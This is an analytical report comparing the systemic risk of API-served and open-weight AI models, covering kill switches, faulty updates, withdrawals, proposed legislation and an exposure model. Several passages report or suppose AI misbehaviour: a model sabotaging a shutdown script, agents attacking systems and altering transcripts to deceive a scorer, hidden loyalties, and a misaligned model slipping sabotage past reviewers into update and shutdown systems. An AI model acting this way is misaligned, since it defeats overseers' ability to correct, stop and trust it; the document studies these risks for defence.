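The lack of a central channel also protects people who run their own copies from orders like the one against Fable 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at the G7 summit in June 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A company that had downloaded it could have kept running it even if a government had ordered Z.ai to close.

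National Law Review adds that Chinese models are "wired to a different panel, in a different capital". This fairly describes Chinese API services and future releases, but it fits less well for weights already on a company's server, which Beijing can't switch off either. American companies that use Chinese models may also have legal risks of their own.

Owners can also repair a fault without waiting for the developer. They can return to an older version even if the developer has stopped supporting it, fine-tune the model against the fault, or add a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. When CrowdStrike published the political phrases that made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, any owner could have started retraining that day. A large bank has staff who could do this, but a dental practice running the same model on its own computer almost certainly does not and would depend on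 whoever installed it.

Nobody can push a harmful update to a copy that its owner has pinned to one version. Owners whose software fetches the newest file under a model's name on Hugging Face have less protection, because they will install whatever the account holder publishes, even if that person stole the account.

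## Can a provider's central control itself cause a widespread failure?

The central control that lets a provider fix every deployment of an API model at once can also damage them all at once. The damage could come from a faulty update, a sudden withdrawal, deliberate misuse by a person or government, or interference by a misaligned model working inside the provider. API customers depend on whoever holds that control, whereas an owner who has pinned an open-weight model to one version is safe from a bad update.

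### Faulty updates

The best-known faulty update from a model provider is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering and got through several checks. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it released the update anyway because automatic evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI later called that decision wrong and promised to treat behaviour problems like this as grounds for blocking a release.

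A provider can also make a model worse for many customers without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days after the bug began. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline that users reported, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

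Faulty updates have therefore happened at two leading providers, but the known harm was bad answers. Concern about worse harm rests on an analogy with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to its Windows customers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A bad model would not crash customers' computers, and they would get the old version back without doing anything. But in 78 minutes, agents with write access could make many changes that restoring the old model would not reverse.

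CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, which is the usual safeguard. How well this works for a model depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose a provider gives an update to 100 of its customers' 10,000 agents for a day, and each agent does 50 tasks. If the fault appears in one task in 1,000, it has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in those 5,000 tasks. At one task in 100,000, the chance is 5%. If the fault is triggered only by a date next year, the trial will not reveal it, however many agents take part.

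### Sudden withdrawal

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took only hours and gave customers no time to prepare. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, criticised the lack of a transition period and wrote that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. The law firm Steptoe described the problem for the legal profession as one of continuity, because a team that had standardised on one model had just seen how that model could disappear indefinitely. It concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool.

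In Britain, Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treated the episode as a question of sovereignty because a letter from a foreign government had cut off the country's access. Americans also lost access, but unlike British users, they can vote for or against the government that sent the letter.

Sudden withdrawal has also happened. There is no public report of it causing an accident, perhaps because Fable 5 was only three days old when it was withdrawn. Withdrawing a model that many agents relied on could do serious damage. An agent that stopped halfway through moving a database, or after deleting old firewall rules but before adding new ones, could leave its owner worse off than if it had never started.

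Ramp's business subscription figures give a rough idea of how many organisations lack an alternative. They imply that at most 15.3% of the businesses it tracked in September paid Anthropic but not OpenAI, and at most 12.1% paid OpenAI but not Anthropic, so most customers of either company had an account with the other.

### Misuse by a person or a government

A single employee has already misused a provider's central control, on a small scale. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.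 The change was crude and users noticed it within hours, but a more careful person with the same access could have done more harm.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a much more serious version is possible, in which the head of a company or state has AI systems trained to appear to serve everyone while secretly serving that leader. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass on the loyalty until models with the same hidden loyalty were working throughout the government and armed forces.

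The argument depends on four conditions. Training must be able to plant a hidden loyalty, which the Sleeper Agents experiments make plausible. The loyalty must survive testing by people looking for it, which is less certain, since three of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment found the planted objective. The small group behind it must hide it from colleagues, and models must reach positions where loyalty to one person would matter. Nobody has publicly documented a secretly loyal model in commercial use, so the argument remains speculative, with some laboratory support.

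Open weights could also contain a secret loyalty, but outsiders would be able to examine the version that contained it. An API provider could add the loyalty after customers had finished testing, in an update they could not inspect.

An outsider might also take over the channel. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers exploited far fewer of those customers, including nine US federal agencies, and went undetected for months. No equivalent attack on an AI provider is known, so the argument for this danger also relies on analogy.

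The clearest case of a government using the channel is the order against Fable 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes the order as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its practical effect as a global kill switch. Whether it was a misuse depends on disputed facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the jailbreak too minor to justify the order. Critics pointed out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court with Anthropic, celebrated the order. But support for the order crossed party lines, and Steptoe notes that Democratic senator Mark Kelly said he agreed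 with the administration.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, but an API customer never receives them. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law might not cover it. He also raises the possibility that a model's dangerous answers could count as controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, however, the government's letter named the two models but no particular answers.

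Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the order a new instrument of state power, used immediately and unilaterally. That seems right even if the government's account of the jailbreak is correct. Because Anthropic controlled access for everyone, the officials did not need to break into its systems or persuade its customers.

### A misaligned model inside the provider

AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that make them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026),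 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not what it can change on its own. To interfere with the channel, a misaligned model would have to get a harmful change into the systems that update or stop models, or into the training of the next model. Human reviewers and automatic monitors would both have to miss the change.

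The harm a misaligned model could do depends partly on which systems it targets. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider merges 50,000 changes a year, a misaligned model sabotages 50 of them, and reviewers miss 5% of the sabotage. If 1% of all changes affect the update and shutdown systems and the model picks changes at random, a sabotaged change would reach those systems about once every 40 years. If the model aimed all 50 attempts at those systems, two or three would get through every year. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model could miss more, because it might be misaligned in the same way.

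There is evidence for parts of this route. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, told OpenAI's model o3 to allow a script to shut down its computer, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the script. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also attacked some of OpenAI's own systems, and some agents altered their transcripts to deceive a scorer. But the agents were trying to do well on a test. There is no public case of a model gaining influence over a provider's updates or shutdown systems.

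In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged this kind of risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. That model was much weaker than the ones that now write most of Anthropic's code. The full route from misalignment to control of the channel is speculative, but the part about access is becoming less so as the providers' figures rise.

Little is public about how providers protect the update channel from their own models. OpenAI uses one model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people must approve access to its weights and that it limits how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic's measures mainly prevent theft. It would be more useful to know how many people must approve an update, whether a model can be one of the approvers, and whether staff could still stop a model if the systems it works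 on failed.

### Who should hold the switch?

Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. The attack made the bill more urgent but did not shape it, since the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, three days before the disclosure.

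The bill covers a company that runs an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical means to stop the system and cut off its users, and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the company to use those means.

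The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by Lawfare on 20 October, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The US bill does name a person to make the decision. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, sees a catch in giving that decision to the Trump administration, which had ordered the Fable 5 shutdown six weeks earlier.

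The bill is vaguer on the other two points. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, but it could range from suspending one account to shutting down a model for everyone. The conditions for an order include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a system hiding an action from a monitor, regardless of how much harm results. They exclude anything that happens in "structured testing", so lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation.

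Critics of the bill warn mostly about the damage a shutdown could do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill with a 1990s government plan to put a chip in telephones that would let officials unlock encrypted calls. It argues that compulsory switches would themselves endanger critical infrastructure.

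The bill only partly addresses this risk. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The paragraph on emergency orders does not repeat either requirement.

The bill barely addresses open weights. A developer that only publishes weights does not seem to offer a hosted service, unless officials decide that a download page is a "similar mechanism". A company that hosts the model would be covered if it earned enough from the model. The only mention of how developers release weights is in a list of factors that the Secretary must consider when updating the definitions each year. The bill would therefore strengthen the central channel where one already exists but add nothing for copied weights.

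Lieu said on 6 August that he wanted the bill passed this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By 20 September it had stalled, and the House was due to be away until after the November elections (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) still described such laws as proposals on 12 November. Other plans, shown in the table, would give the switch to someone else (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026; WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026; Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

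| Plan | Who could order a stop | What would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A hosted system, wholly or in part | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops the model | An advanced model sold in the United States | Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track request on 16 September |
| Frontier Act | The Commerce Secretary | A company's AI development, if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July |
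| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | The organisation that runs the agents | One request, session or agent, or everything on the account | Existing product |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Whoever issues the licences | Computing on unlicensed chips | Proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security |

The last two controls don't depend on where the model's weights are. MuleSoft's product blocks the credentials an agent needs, so it could stop an agent on an open-weight model as easily as one on Claude, though only for one organisation. Licensed chips could, in principle, stop copied weights that nobody can recall, but whoever issued the licences could then shut down far more than one model. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that broader interventions cause more collateral damage, and advise officials to look for the least disruptive one that would end the incident. To do that, officials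 need to know where the incident started and who controls each way of stopping it, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face several days to work out in July.

### Are closed models single points of failure?

Many technology companies argue that the danger is having so few providers. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 and published by Microsoft, warns that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates a "small number of single points of failure". It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many teams can find and fix flaws in open ones. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reports give lower numbers because companies kept joining.

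Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models, so they have a commercial interest in its argument. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights, and considers the concern reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

The letter's signatories admit the main objection to their argument, which is that released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a good reply to concerns about misuse, but it doesn't explain how to withdraw a faulty model.

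Anthropic is not among the letter's signatories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for mandatory testing by outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model found to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. For an open-weight model, government would have to use this power before release, because it could block little afterwards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. However, Lieu said the matter was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, which supports part of the letter's case.

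A single point of failure can be the provider or the model itself. Suppose 10,000 agents run on one API model, and another 10,000 run on one open-weight model that ten hosts serve equally. A bad update, a shutdown order or a corrupt employee at the API provider could affect all 10,000 of its agents, while the same problem at one host could affect 1,000. But a harmful disposition from training could affect all 10,000 agents in either group. Opening the weights spreads control among hosts, which all still run the same model. A customer who wants protection from both kinds of failure needs a second, unrelated model that they have already tested with their own agents.

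## Which is riskier once size, likeness and speed are counted together?

Providers can shut down API models quickly, which makes those models safer if the same number of agents is at risk either way and both faults are noticed equally soon. Neither condition is likely to hold, so a fairer comparison needs to count how many privileged footholds have the fault at once and how long they keep it. No published study seems to have worked out both for AI agents, so the calculation below is new and untested, and its inputs are assumptions.

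### Peak and exposure

Let N be the number of privileged deployments in the world, s the share of them that run on one lineage, and k the fraction of those copies that keep the disposition. The peak P is the largest number of footholds that have the fault at the same time:

P = N × s × k

Let D be the number of days before somebody detects the fault, and F the average number of further days before a copy is fixed, replaced or shut down. The exposure X, in foothold-days, is

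X = P × (D + F)

One faulty foothold for 100 days counts the same as 100 faulty footholds for one day, so P has to be reported next to X.

Lopez and Nkameni (2026) use a similar multiplication in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* to model what an insurer would pay if a cloud company failed. In their severe case, the failure hits every customer of that company for the same length of time. A customer's loss is its turnover, times the share of its cloud work that depends on the company, times an amount that grows with the length of the outage. They call the assumption that every customer is hit "very conservative", and setting k to 1 for an API model is also very conservative.

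Neither P nor X includes the chance that a bad disposition exists. Lopez and Nkameni also leave out the probability of their severe case, because nobody can estimate it for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

### A worked example

Assume 100,000 privileged deployments in total.

| Assumption | API model | Open-weight lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of privileged deployments | 40% | 10% |
| Copies that keep the disposition | 100% | 70% |
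| Days to detect the fault | 7 | 30 |
| Time to fix after detection | 0.19 days | Never for 10% of copies; a half-life of 60 days for the rest |

The 0.19 days is the 4 hours 38 minutes between the order against Claude Fable 5 and the first error in Willison's script. The other figures are guesses, and nobody knows the real shares.

A half-life of 60 days means that owners fix half of the remaining copies every 60 days. The share of copies still faulty t days after detection is then

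0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−t/60)

The average time to fix covers only the year after detection. The 10% of copies that nobody fixes add 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 days. The other 90% would take 60/ln 2 = 86.6 days on average, or 85.3 if the count stops after 365 days, so they add 0.9 × 85.3 = 76.8 days. The total is about 113 days.

| Result | API model | Open-weight lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Peak P | 40,000 | 7,000 |
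| Average days with the fault | 7.19 | 143 |
| Exposure X, in foothold-days | 288,000 | 1.0 million |
| Footholds still faulty a year after detection | 0 | About 790 |

The API model's peak risk is almost six times as high, but the open lineage's risk lasts so much longer that its total exposure is 3.5 times as large.

The API model has lower exposure than the open lineage only if someone notices the fault soon enough. Their exposures are equal when 40,000 × (D + 0.19) is 1.0 million, which makes D, the detection time, about 25 days. If detection takes longer, the API model is worse on both measures. In 2026, OpenAI took 9 days to trace the attack on Hugging Face and up to 54 to find the breach of the Medicare portal, although those incidents involved its own agents, not its customers'.

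Detection also takes up 97% of the time in the API example. Stopping the model instantly instead of in 0.19 days would save 7,600 foothold-days, while noticing the fault one day sooner would save 40,000.

### Do copies really get fixed on such a curve?

Security researchers have used this kind of curve for years. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson of Georgetown University (2022) describe patch installation as exponential, with half of vulnerable machines patched in about 100 days. Combining this with the time it takes to write patches and attacks, they estimate that the share of machines open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. They also find that installing patches faster helps more than writing them faster. For open weights, this suggests that a developer who produced a corrected model overnight would gain little if owners were slow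 to install it.

The assumption that 10% of copies are never fixed needs its own justification, since an exponential curve eventually falls to zero. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* found that old vulnerabilities do not reliably die out, so it measures persistence separately from half-life. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* warns against averages because organisations close about half of their vulnerabilities in the first month and then leave a long tail. The 113-day average has the same problem, since the unfixed 10% account for about a third of it.

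*Aftershock* (2026) provides a recent comparison. It measured how long fixes for Linux took to reach 197 monthly versions of Android's core software.

| | Assumed curve for open weights | *Aftershock*, lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to fix | 70 | 71 |
| Average days to fix | 113 | 117 |
| Not fixed after 60 days | 55% | 56% |
| Not fixed after 90 days | 42% | 44% |

The match is a coincidence, since nobody fitted the assumed curve to these data, and it is less reassuring than it looks. *Aftershock* could measure a delay for only 201 of the 719 cases in which a version had received its fix, so its figures describe the slower cases. But they also exclude the time between a software version receiving a fix and the fix reaching people's phones. In the eight cases followed to devices, every fix took more than 60 days to arrive and half took more than 180.

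Self-hosted AI software seems to do much worse. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked exposed Ollama servers, like those in the SentinelLABS census, and checked which ran versions with five known security flaws. Between the two dates it compared, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses upgraded, while 30% to 65% disappeared. Some of the machines that disappeared may have moved to another address or behind a firewall without being fixed. Even if all of them are counted as fixed, between 32% and 70% of the addresses remained vulnerable. Using that range instead of 10% as the share that is never fixed raises the open lineage's exposure to between 1.4 and 2.2 million foothold-days.

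Upgrading Ollama is a different task from replacing a model, and few of these servers are likely to be privileged footholds, so the 10% may still be about right for companies with proper IT staff. But the formula wrongly assumes that the number of faulty copies only falls after detection. In the study, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared with software older than the fix, and people can similarly keep installing a faulty open-weight model from a forgotten file or old instructions.

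### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Peak, API | Peak, open | Exposure, API (millions) | Exposure, open (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 7,000 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Open lineage also has a 40% share | 40,000 | 28,000 | 0.29 | 4.01 |
| Only 30% of API deployments show the disposition | 12,000 | 7,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
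| All open copies keep the disposition | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| API fault takes 54 days to detect | 40,000 | 7,000 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Both faults take 312 days to detect | 40,000 | 7,000 | 12.49 | 2.98 |
| 5% of API deployments stay out of reach for a year | 40,000 | 7,000 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Open copies have a half-life of 30 days | 40,000 | 7,000 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Open copies have a half-life of 100 days | 40,000 | 7,000 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
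| Commercial hosts run all open copies and replace them in a day | 40,000 | 7,000 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

If the two had equal shares, the open lineage's exposure would be 14 times the API model's, and the API model would be worse on both measures only if its fault went unnoticed for more than 100 days. Much of the case against the API model therefore depends on the assumption that it has four times as many footholds. That assumption may not hold for long, because open-weight use has grown fast among corporate customers.

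The 312-day figure comes from *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), which cites a study of 18 software flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. A disposition that appears only after a rare trigger could go unnoticed for at least as long. In that case, the provider's quick shutdown barely reduces total exposure, and the API model's larger share gives it four times the exposure of the open-weight model.

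The row on unreachable deployments covers closed models on isolated networks, such as military ones that Anthropic cannot access. If 2,000 of the 40,000 API deployments stayed faulty for a year, they would add 730,000 foothold-days, enough to make the API model no better than the open lineage. If their owners replaced the model as quickly as owners of open weights do, the API model would lose its advantage once 16% of its deployments were unreachable.

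Commercial hosts reduce the exposure of open weights. If they ran every copy, the open lineage would have a smaller peak and less exposure than the API model. But they would have to run about nine-tenths of the copies for its exposure to fall to the API model's level, because the remaining tenth would still take months to fix.

### When the damage takes only hours

If a date or a widely forwarded message triggered every faulty agent at once and they finished within hours, or within seconds as the agent at PocketOS did, no provider or owner could react in time. The damage would then depend on P alone, and the API model would be almost six times as bad. The 30 days or the 113 days would matter only for harm the agents did afterwards.

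Most dispositions would probably fall between that case and one where harm builds up slowly. Let h be the daily rate at which a faulty agent does irreversible damage. An agent that has the fault for t days does such damage with probability 1 − e^(−ht). When h is small, this probability is about ht, so the expected number of damaged organisations is about h times the exposure X. When h is large, the probability is close to 1, and the expected number approaches the peak P.

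| Daily rate of irreversible damage, h | Expected number damaged, API model | Expected number damaged, open lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 290 | 900 |
| 1% | 2,800 | 4,500 |
| 2.2% | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| 10% | 20,500 | 7,000 |
| Immediate | 40,000 | 7,000 |

With the worked example's inputs, the API model and the open lineage do equal damage at a rate of about 2.2% a day, or one destructive act per agent every 45 days. The API model does more damage only if the disposition acts more often than that. But a fault that destroyed something every few weeks at each of 40,000 organisations should be detected within a week, so the lower part of the table probably overstates the harm from an API model unless a trigger sets off all the agents together.

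### What the formulas leave out

This comparison counts a foothold in a dental practice as much as one in a power company. Weighting each foothold by importance would be better, as Lopez and Nkameni do with turnover, but nobody has the data. With the inputs above, the open lineage's footholds would have to be 5.7 times as important on average as the API model's for the two weighted peaks to match. That is conceivable if isolated industrial sites tend to use open weights.

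The formulas also assume that faulty agents act independently. If agents coordinate, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, they may do more than the same number acting independently, and may capture systems whose owners never used the model. P would then be the starting number, not the peak. Coordination probably makes the API model's larger group more dangerous than comparing 40,000 with 7,000 suggests.

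A model may also keep a harmful disposition after the repair. If it behaves well whenever somebody tests it, the owner will record it as fixed when it is not. For an API model, the danger is that the fallback model has the same fault. A 5% chance that this happens and lasts a year adds 730,000 expected foothold-days, the same as if the fix could not reach 5% of deployments.

Owners of an open-weight model need to know what triggers it, but publishing the trigger also reveals it to anyone who can email their agents. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports that the volume of attacks on some flaws rose by up to five orders of magnitude once the flaws were public. It also cites a study of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023, which attackers took five days on average to start using. An API provider can stop the model before it publishes the trigger. For copies of an open-weight model that stay in use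 for months, a foothold-day after the announcement is probably worse than one before it.

The formulas leave out the staff needed for repairs. Suppose a deployment counts as safe only when somebody has checked what its agent left behind, and the world's incident responders can check 1,000 deployments a day. After an API shutdown, 40,000 deployments would join the queue at once and wait 20 days on average, adding 800,000 foothold-days and making the API model slightly worse than the open lineage overall. Owners of the open lineage would fix at most about 73 copies a day, so no queue would form. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* takes repair staff into account and finds that a firm's expected loss is higher with uniform software than with diverse software, so diversity is worth having even for a firm that doesn't mind risk. Queues like the one after an API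 shutdown may help explain that result.

Shutting down a model also disrupts the work of customers who rely on it. Lopez and Nkameni's formula can estimate the loss from a 19-day outage, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable. A customer without a backup that needs two more days to return gradually to normal would lose the equivalent of 20 days' work. If a backup starts after one day and does 80% of the work, the loss falls to 4.8 days. Across 40,000 customers without backups, the loss would be 800,000 days of work, whereas a dormant disposition does no harm until it acts. A provider with weak evidence of a fault might well hesitate, and each day it waits adds 40,000 foothold-days.

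Insurers have particular reason to care about the peak. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public product that covers one model's failure across many insured companies. Insurance works when most customers have no claim in a given month. A faulty model, or a regulator's order to withdraw one, would bring claims from all its users at once, and a premium that covered this worst case would be more than customers would plausibly pay.

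### Two lineages in one organisation

An organisation can respond to a high peak by using more than one lineage, but the effect depends on how it divides the work. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* summarises a 2006 paper by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria that separates failures that spread within a firm from failures that hit many firms. Attacks by insiders, for example, tend to affect many systems in one firm but few other firms. Agents that run on one widely used model could fail both across a firm's systems and across many firms.

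Suppose 40,000 organisations each have one privileged agent on model A, and consider what happens when they bring in an unrelated model B.

| Arrangement | Organisations that a fault in A could damage | Organisations that a fault in B could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with A | 40,000 | 0 |
| Half the organisations move to B | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Every organisation adds an agent on B with the same permissions | 40,000 | 40,000 |
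| B must approve A's changes but has no credentials | 40,000 × the share of harmful changes that B lets through | 0, though B could block good changes |
| B is on standby without credentials | 40,000 | 0 until the organisation switches |

Moving half the organisations from A to B halves the peak from any one fault. Adding B everywhere alongside A leaves A's peak unchanged and creates a second way in, the drawback Schneier saw in running two operating systems. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the same problem with servers, where each extra server is another point of failure if an attacker can subvert the whole group through any one of them.

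Ordinary software has had this problem. Schneier on Security's *Research on Patch Deployment* describes a flaw in code shared by Adobe's Flash Player and Reader. Adobe updated the two through separate channels, and users patched them at different rates, so a computer with a repaired Flash Player could still be open to attack through Reader. Similarly, a company that removed a faulty coding agent might still have the same model inside customer-service software bought from another supplier under another name.

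When model B checks model A's work, harm requires both to fail, so the risk depends partly on the covariance between their failures, as in Ghanem's formula for AI-written code. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately developed programs rarely fail independently, and that in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product of the two failure rates. In principle, the covariance can be negative if the checker is strongest where the other model is weakest.

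Buying the checker from another company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes from the model it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions and estimated how alike two models are from how well their raw answers compress together. The score for shared wrong answers, where 0 means no more than chance, averaged 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the pairs least alike, which is still above chance.

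*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers, so a company that pairs the two strongest models on the market may gain less than it expects. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. That experiment used only six set-ups, but a second stage of checking helped most when its errors overlapped least with those of the model it replaced, regardless of model family.

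Two models can make the same mistakes without sharing a hidden trigger. Using B to check A therefore probably protects better against a bad disposition in A than these results imply, provided B can recognise the harmful change as harmful.

Keeping B on standby doesn't lower A's peak, but it makes A easier to stop, so the organisation can stop its agents on a suspicion instead of waiting for the provider to be sure. Leung and colleagues add that a second supplier helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal", which means the organisation has already run its own work on B. B needs credentials for that rehearsal. If nobody revokes them afterwards, B is no longer on standby, and the organisation has a second privileged foothold.
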